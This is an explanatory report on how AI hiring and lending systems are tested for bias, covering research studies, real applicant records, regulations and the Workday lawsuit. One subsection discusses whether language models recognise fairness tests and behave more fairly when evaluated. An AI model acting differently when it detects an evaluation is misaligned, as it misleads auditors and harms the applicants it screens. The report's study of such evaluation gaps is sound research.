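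Testers should therefore pair a swap test with a competence check. For example, they could submit a chef's résumé for an accounting job and confirm that it scores well below an accountant's. Without this check, an employer might choose the least competent system because it has the smallest gaps. The gaps may also grow in later versions, since a system that reads résumés more carefully has more opportunity to react to signals of race or sex.

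Webster also found that some models gave candidates lower scores simply because their résumés contained demographic signals. If a model lowers all these candidates' scores by the same amount, comparing the groups will show no gap, so the tester also needs a version of each résumé with no demographic signal.

### Systems that take several steps

An AI agent may gather information before it decides, and it could treat groups differently at that stage. Suppose a lending agent asks 20% of group B for proof of income but only 10% of group A, and refuses anyone who doesn't reply. A tester who gives the agent complete applications and compares its decisions would miss this difference.

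In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) took a first step towards testing for it. They wrote invented profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage, and gave each profile six names that signalled different combinations of race and sex. In one condition, the model could request one more piece of information before deciding. In others, it had to reason step by step or simulate a debate between an advocate and a sceptic. Each decision was still a single query, and the model never received the information it requested, so the benchmark doesn't yet test an agent that acts on what it finds.

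Requests for more information did not differ reliably between groups. In hiring, Claude Haiku asked for more information in 10 of 60 cases with Black women's names and 5 of 60 with White women's names, but chance could easily explain this (p = 0.78 across all six groups). With so few cases, only a difference of roughly 15 percentage points or more was likely to be detected. The more elaborate instructions did not steadily widen the gaps between groups either, although the study was too small to rule out such an effect.

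Morla and colleagues found small differences in hiring scores. Of 34 combinations of model, field and instructions, four showed a significant difference between groups after correction for multiple testing. All four were in hiring and involved Claude Sonnet, Claude Fable or Llama 3.1 8B. White men's names received the lowest average scores in all four, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. In one case, Claude Sonnet advanced White men in 24 of 48 decisions and Black women in 31 of 48. The ratio of these two rates, 0.77, is below the 80% rule's threshold, but it comes from only 24 invented profiles.

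The study also shows how a test can exaggerate bias. An early draft compared two quantities: the spread between the highest and lowest of six scores, one for each group, and the difference between two runs of an identical prompt. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which the researchers first read as substantial disparity. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually further apart than two random numbers are. For normally distributed scores, the expected ratio is

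$$\frac{E[\text{range of 6}]}{E[\text{range of 2}]}=\frac{2.534}{1.128}\approx 2.25$$

so almost all of the apparent disparity was noise. The correct baseline is the spread among six repeated runs.

Several agents working together could also produce a bias that none has alone. Morla and colleagues cite a credit-scoring simulation in which Madigan and colleagues found such a bias. Testing each agent separately would not have revealed it.

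### Systems that learn from feedback

A system can also become biased after it has passed a test. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago. Language models assigned candidates from four invented ethnic groups to jobs and then learned whether each hire had succeeded. Every candidate was equally likely to succeed in any job, but the models still developed biases about the groups.

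Human players of the same game had developed biases from early bad luck. If the first Tufa doctor failed, a player was unlikely to hire another, and so was unlikely to learn that the failure was due to chance. An employer's AI system could develop biases in the same way if it keeps a record of past hires and uses it in later decisions. A swap test before release would miss this bias because it would not yet exist, so the employer would have to repeat the test on the system with its accumulated record.

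### Can models recognise a fairness test?

A language model might behave more fairly when it recognises a test than it does in ordinary use. A bare prompt about an invented candidate with a strongly race-coded name looks quite unlike a real application, but just like many published audits that a model could have seen in training.

There is little direct evidence on whether this affects fairness tests. Karvonen and Marks note that if a model detects that it is being evaluated, it is hard to tell from its answers alone whether it is reasoning fairly or only complying for the test. They did not check whether the models they tested detected the evaluation. Detection would produce small gaps in a simple test and larger ones in a realistic test, but the added context or the lower acceptance rate could also explain that pattern.

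Submitting each version in a separate query, as Morla and colleagues did, prevents the model from comparing them, but it could still identify a single invented profile as a test. Real applications with minimal edits, sent through the employer's own prompt, would be harder to identify as tests. Testers with access to a model's internals could also look for signs that it is processing race or sex when its answers appear neutral. Karvonen and Marks tried this and found suggestive signs, but from too few models to draw firm conclusions.

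### What happened to real applicants

Records of real decisions avoid most of these problems. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company whose software screened job applicants for employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

The software assessed applicants using online games rather than résumés. The games were designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thinking. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model then recommended applicants whose results resembled the employees'. On average, it recommended 58% of applicants, and employers typically rejected the rest.

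Bommasani and colleagues followed US guidance on adverse impact, which compares each group with the group selected at the highest rate and combines the 80% rule with a test of statistical significance. They calculated the rates across all positions and then for each position separately, leaving out any group with fewer than 30 applicants for a position. The last column is corrected for multiple testing.

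| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Ratio to the highest rate | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

The pooled figures easily pass the 80% rule, as they did in an earlier analysis by the company's researchers. But more than one position in ten had an adverse impact on Black applicants. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants, and the positions with an adverse impact on Asian applicants received 15% of theirs. If each group had been recommended for the positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

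Comparing each group with whichever group did best exaggerates differences somewhat, for the same reason that a spread over six groups does. But that exaggeration would affect all four groups, and the method found adverse impact on White or Hispanic applicants in fewer than 1% of positions, so noise can't explain most of the results for Black and Asian applicants.

Pooling results across branches can hide a gap in approval rates. Suppose the example lender opens a second branch, with the same number of applicants, in a city where 20% of group A and 80% of group B live in the favoured postcode. That branch approves 10% of group A and 40% of group B, the reverse of the first branch's rates. Across both branches, the lender approves 25% of each group, so the pooled gap is zero even though each branch has a gap of 30 points.

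Analysing each position separately reduces statistical power because the samples are smaller. With 100 applicants in each of two groups, selection rates of 58% and 46% would fall short of the 80% rule, but the difference would not be statistically significant. About 60% of applicants also had no recorded race, which left many positions with too few applicants of known race to analyse, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated the total adverse impact.

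A swap test could not have found these disparities, because the models received game results, with no name or stated race to change. Relabelling an applicant would have had no effect, as with the example lender. The disparities arose because game results differed between groups and each model rewarded different results. To detect them, an auditor needs to know who applied and how the model scored them.

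Pymetrics had also tried to prevent adverse impact before it used the models. In a study it funded, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and found that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact. A model can satisfy such a constraint on its training data and still fail it in use if applicants differ from the people in that data. Bommasani and colleagues did not establish that this was the cause, but their results show that a check during training can't replace monitoring of real outcomes.

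The study did not examine whether the games predict performance at work, which would be central to any legal justification for using them.

The records also showed a harm that testing one model at a time would miss. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation from the software. If each position had independently rejected 42% of applicants, the average rate, only about one person in 6,000 would have been rejected from all ten. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline and also found that more people were rejected from every position they applied to than chance would produce. A likely reason is that the models reused each applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so a pattern of play that one model scored poorly could also lower the same person's scores for other positions.

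The rejected applicants were still suitable for some jobs. When pymetrics ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models, every applicant received recommendations from at least 52 of the models. But an applicant would have to know which positions to apply for.

### Occupations with opposite gaps

An average can also hide opposite gaps in a controlled experiment. *Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, studied AI systems that write and screen résumés. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six language models generated 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with the candidate's gender assigned at random in the prompt. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify the assigned gender 81% of the time.

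The average gap in screening scores was close to zero, but women were at a disadvantage in some male-dominated occupations and at an advantage in some female-dominated ones. Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School, commenting in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), puts the difference at about 2.7% of the score in the most segregated occupations. Where women held fewer than 10% of jobs, a female candidate was 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening. He argues that auditors should test each occupation separately, since a system can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation.

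Instructing the models was a poor remedy. Asking them to be neutral had very little effect, and asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, far more than the original gap. Giving the models more specific details about education and experience reduced some of the differences in the résumés they wrote.

In *Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation*, Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) also found gender gaps that varied by occupation. They used more than 14,000 artificial Mexican CVs in six occupational categories and changed only the name and stated gender. The effect therefore doesn't depend entirely on AI-written résumés describing men and women differently.

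These results are hard to reconcile with those of Karvonen and Marks, who found that models favoured women for IT jobs, a male-dominated field. The disagreement could be due to the studies' different models or prompts, or to the November study's résumés, whose wording could differ along with the candidate's gender. An employer can't tell from either study which gender its own system will favour, so it would have to test that system on the jobs it is filling.

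## Which of these tests do laws and developers use before release?

An employer can learn how its own system behaves only by testing it, but few laws require a counterfactual test. The rules described here mostly require selection rates by group, documents, or reasons after a refusal. Developers run swap tests on their models, but they choose which tests to run and which results to publish.

### New York City's bias audits

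Local Law 144 is the closest thing to a compulsory fairness test. Employers and employment agencies in New York City may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each category's selection rate by that of the most selected category. This is the same ratio as in the 80% rule, and the city calls it the impact ratio. The auditor calculates it for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, but not for age or disability. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median.

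The auditor must use records of real applicants if there are enough, and may otherwise use test data. The rule does not require the auditor to change an input, measure sensitivity or check an explanation.

Local Law 144 also sets no minimum ratio for using a tool, though the employer must first publish the ratios on its website. In one of the rule's examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" puts 75% of Hispanic men above the median but only 25% of Asian women, a ratio of 0.33. Chance could explain much of this difference, because the example includes only 16 Hispanic men and 12 Asian women, and these groups have the highest and lowest rates of 14 small categories. The rule doesn't require a significance test, which would help readers judge this.

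The median is a poor dividing line for an employer who interviews only the top 5% of applicants, because two groups could be equally likely to score above it while one group gets nearly all the highest scores. Employers can also rely on an audit that pools several employers' records. Pooling may hide gaps in particular jobs, as it did in the pymetrics data.

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer who gives the tool's score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight doesn't need an audit.

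*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) puts the penalties at up to $1,500 per violation. A state comptroller's audit from December 2025 found that enforcement has been weak. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act covers more kinds of testing but specifies less about each. It classes AI for recruitment and credit scoring as high-risk. Before selling such a system, the provider must test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The provider must also examine the system's data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and make the system resilient to errors. People affected by a decision can ask the organisation using the system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements.

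A provider could use all three kinds of test to meet these duties, but the Act doesn't name any of them or set a fairness measure. For most of these uses, the provider assesses its own compliance. Whether a system like the example lender passes would therefore depend on which measure the provider chose.

An amendment to the EU AI Act has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

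### Refused credit and disparate impact in the United States

US law requires lenders to give refused applicants an accurate explanation. A lender must send the reasons, or tell the applicant that she can ask for them, generally within 30 days. Under the official interpretation, the lender must name a factor behind the refusal even if applicants might not see how it relates to repaying a loan.

This amounts to a legal requirement of faithfulness, but the regulation doesn't prescribe a test for it. So lenders choose their own method of deriving the reasons and don't have to check those reasons before putting a model into use.

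The status of disparate impact depends on the field and on who brings the case. In credit, the rule that took effect in July 2026 removed it from the lending regulation, and the lawsuit filed in October challenges that removal. In employment, Congress wrote disparate impact into civil rights law in 1991, so federal agencies can't abolish it, but they can decline to enforce it. An executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to give such cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles job discrimination complaints, then told its staff to close its pending disparate-impact charges, though job applicants can still sue.

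### Colorado

In 2024, Colorado passed a broad AI law that never took effect. Its replacement, signed in May 2026, drops the requirements for impact assessments, risk programmes and reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Those requirements were the most likely to have led companies to test for bias.

The remaining requirements mostly apply after a decision. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, an organisation that uses AI in an important decision must send anyone who gets an adverse outcome a plain-language description of the system's role within 30 days. That person can ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision. The description might not explain the reasons for the decision, and the attorney general must issue rules clarifying what the notice should contain.

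On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the starting date for Colorado's new AI law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by x.AI could delay it. The attorney general published draft rules in October and said that enforcement would at first focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objects for the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026).

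### What the Workday case turns on

*Mobley v. Workday* is a closely watched US lawsuit over AI in hiring. Workday sells recruitment software, and some of its features rate how well an applicant matches a job. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after more than 100 rejections. The judge has allowed disparate-impact claims but rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*.

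More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In June 2026, the judge also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software screens people out using "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in employment (Insurance Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). In September, the plaintiffs asked to bring their race, sex, age and disability claims as a class action. On 10 November, Workday opposed this and asked the court to split the age claim into individual cases. The court will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. It has not yet decided whether the software discriminates.

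According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the plaintiffs must show a significant disparate impact on a protected group, identify the practice responsible, and show that the practice caused the impact.

A swap test can't establish disparate impact, because that requires the outcomes of real applicants in each group. It could help establish causation by showing whether the software lowers a score when a tester changes a detail such as a graduation year. The plaintiffs argue that Mobley's degree from Morehouse College could have signalled his race. Karvonen and Marks found that language models reacted to membership of that college's alumni network, but their experiment did not involve Workday's software.

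The plaintiffs have had trouble getting data on real applicants. Workday says in filings summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) that their expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because people who join such a lawsuit have mostly been rejected, and their accounts would look alike even if the features had changed other applicants' chances.

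Workday has run its own bias tests, but the plaintiffs can't see them. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* describes a May 2026 ruling that attorney-client privilege protects the test data because Workday's lawyers selected it to give legal advice. The court also found that Workday did not have to hand over its customers' applicant records, but did have to produce reports on its own workforce because it hires with the same tools. The district judge let the privilege ruling stand in June, according to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*.

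A company can therefore tell the public that it tests for bias and still withhold the results from people who sue it. Houston Harbaugh warns that the company risks losing this protection if it cites favourable results in its defence, or if it ran the tests to satisfy a regulator. California's employment regulations, by contrast, give employers a reason to have results they are willing to show. Since October 2025, the regulations have made evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to discrimination claims.

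### What AI developers publish

OpenAI's most detailed published swap test is *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, from October 2024. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, so Tyna Eloundou and colleagues tested whether the name affected its answers. They generated answers to the same requests under names associated with different sexes and racial groups. A language model then judged whether the differences reflected a harmful stereotype, so people didn't have to read private chats. For example, when asked for five simple projects for "ECE", ChatGPT suggested early childhood education projects to Jessica and electrical and computer engineering projects to William.

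Harmful stereotypes appeared in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% for older models on some kinds of task. The judging model's ratings matched those of human raters over 90% of the time for gender but less often for race, so the results for race are less reliable. The study covered ordinary chats, so its low rate is only weak evidence about how a model would screen CVs.

Developers also publish a system card or model card with each major release. These are three from 2025:

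| Model | Fairness results in the card |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Accuracy on BBQ, a public set of questions about social stereotypes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | Accuracy and a bias score on BBQ, and a comparison of answers to prompts from opposing political viewpoints |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | No results by demographic group; changes in safety violations, tone and unjustified refusals since the previous model |

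BBQ tests whether a model relies on a stereotype when a text doesn't say which of two people did something. Its questions are public, so they may be in a model's training data. Anthropic's political comparison is a swap test, but it swaps viewpoints rather than protected attributes. None of the three cards reports how often changing a name changes a hiring or loan decision.

Anthropic had published such a test for Claude 2 in December 2023. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* covered 70 kinds of decision, and Anthropic released the prompts, so Yang and colleagues could later reanalyse them as DiscrimEval. OpenAI's name study used private chats that outsiders cannot access, so they can run a similar study but cannot repeat the original. Newer models have since replaced all three models in the table, and a developer can change its tests from one card to the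 next.

### A staffing company's own procedure

Organisations that use AI rarely describe their internal tests in detail. An exception is the procedure presented by Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, most of whom work for the Indian arm of the staffing company ManpowerGroup. It works as follows:

1. Language models write CVs with no identity details, some suitable for the job and some not.
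2. They produce nine versions of each, with different combinations of sex, ethnic origin, age, distance from work, languages and disability.
3. Software summarises each CV's skills and experience, scores the summary by its similarity to the job description, and ranks the candidates.
4. Nine measures compare each version with the neutral one, or check how well the ranking picks out suitable candidates. Each result is a pass, a fail or "investigate".

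Including unsuitable candidates lets the test catch a system that promotes unqualified people from a favoured group. In an example with five jobs and 100 candidates, the procedure produced 86 passes, four results to investigate and no fails. One of the four concerned the neutral CVs, so it was unrelated to bias. Seven of the passes came from comparing the neutral version with itself.

A serious weakness is that the software ranks each CV only against others of the same version. If it took 0.02 off the score of every CV in one version, their order would stay the same and so would every measure based on rank. The remaining measure, the average change in score, allows a difference of up to 0.02. The penalty would therefore cause no new warnings, although it could push those candidates off a real shortlist that included other people.

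Yashwant and colleagues also define the impact ratio differently from New York. Theirs measures how stable the shortlist is, as the share of the neutral version's top ten who stay in the top ten after the edit. That share was between 84% and 92%. Without a paraphrase baseline, it is unclear how much of the change came from the new wording.

The report combines all the results into one number:

$$\text{risk score}=\frac{3\,n_{\text{fail}}+n_{\text{investigate}}}{3\,n_{\text{total}}}$$

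The example scored 4/270, or about 1.5%, and anything below 15% counts as low risk. If the system had instead failed all nine measures for one version and passed everything else, it would have scored 27/270, or 10%, which still counts as low risk. An average over groups is a bad way to summarise discrimination that affects only one of them.

Yashwant and colleagues say their figures come from a single run and don't describe any particular system in use. They want repeated trials before anyone relies on such results externally, including for legal purposes. The company has not released the code, prompts, CVs or audit report, but it will consider individual requests for access.

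### The example lender under each rule

The example lender shows how much the outcome depends on what a rule measures. Suppose the lender screens job applicants in the same way, so that New York's rule applies.

| Rule | Result for the example lender |
|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | A published impact ratio of 0.10/0.40, or 0.25, with no bar on further use |
| Reasons for refusing credit | The letter that names only income is false for the 250 high earners refused because of their postcode |
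| US lending regulation since July 2026 | No violation unless the lender meant the postcode rule to help or hurt people by group |
| Colorado's 2027 law | A notice to each refused applicant and human review on request, but no comparison of groups |
| EU AI Act | An examination of the data for bias, by a measure that the provider chooses |

The impact ratio of 0.25 reveals a disparity that a swap test misses completely. Only the swap test detects a problem with the odd lender, which approves 40% of each group by favouring opposite postcodes. Its impact ratio is 1.00, but relabelling applicants while keeping their postcodes would change the decision for every high earner, a flip rate of 50%. An employer with a system like this could report an impact ratio of 1.00 in its Local Law 144 audit.

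The impact ratio also can't identify which applicants were treated unfairly. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes finding them by replacing each person's protected attributes and proxies with those of the better-treated group and scoring the person again. In a test on census data, checking 5% of decisions this way found 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group membership. This comparison favors the method, because Barach defines a harmed person as someone whose decision changes under that same replacement. Correcting the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio, but not to legal parity, because the remaining inputs, which counted as legitimate qualifications, were also correlated with the protected attributes.

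For the example lender, the result depends on how the auditor classifies postcode. If the auditor treats postcode as a proxy, the method flags the 250 high earners outside the favoured postcode. Approving them would bring both groups' approval rates to 50% and the ratio to 1. If the auditor treats postcode as a legitimate qualification, the method flags nobody and the ratio stays at 0.25.
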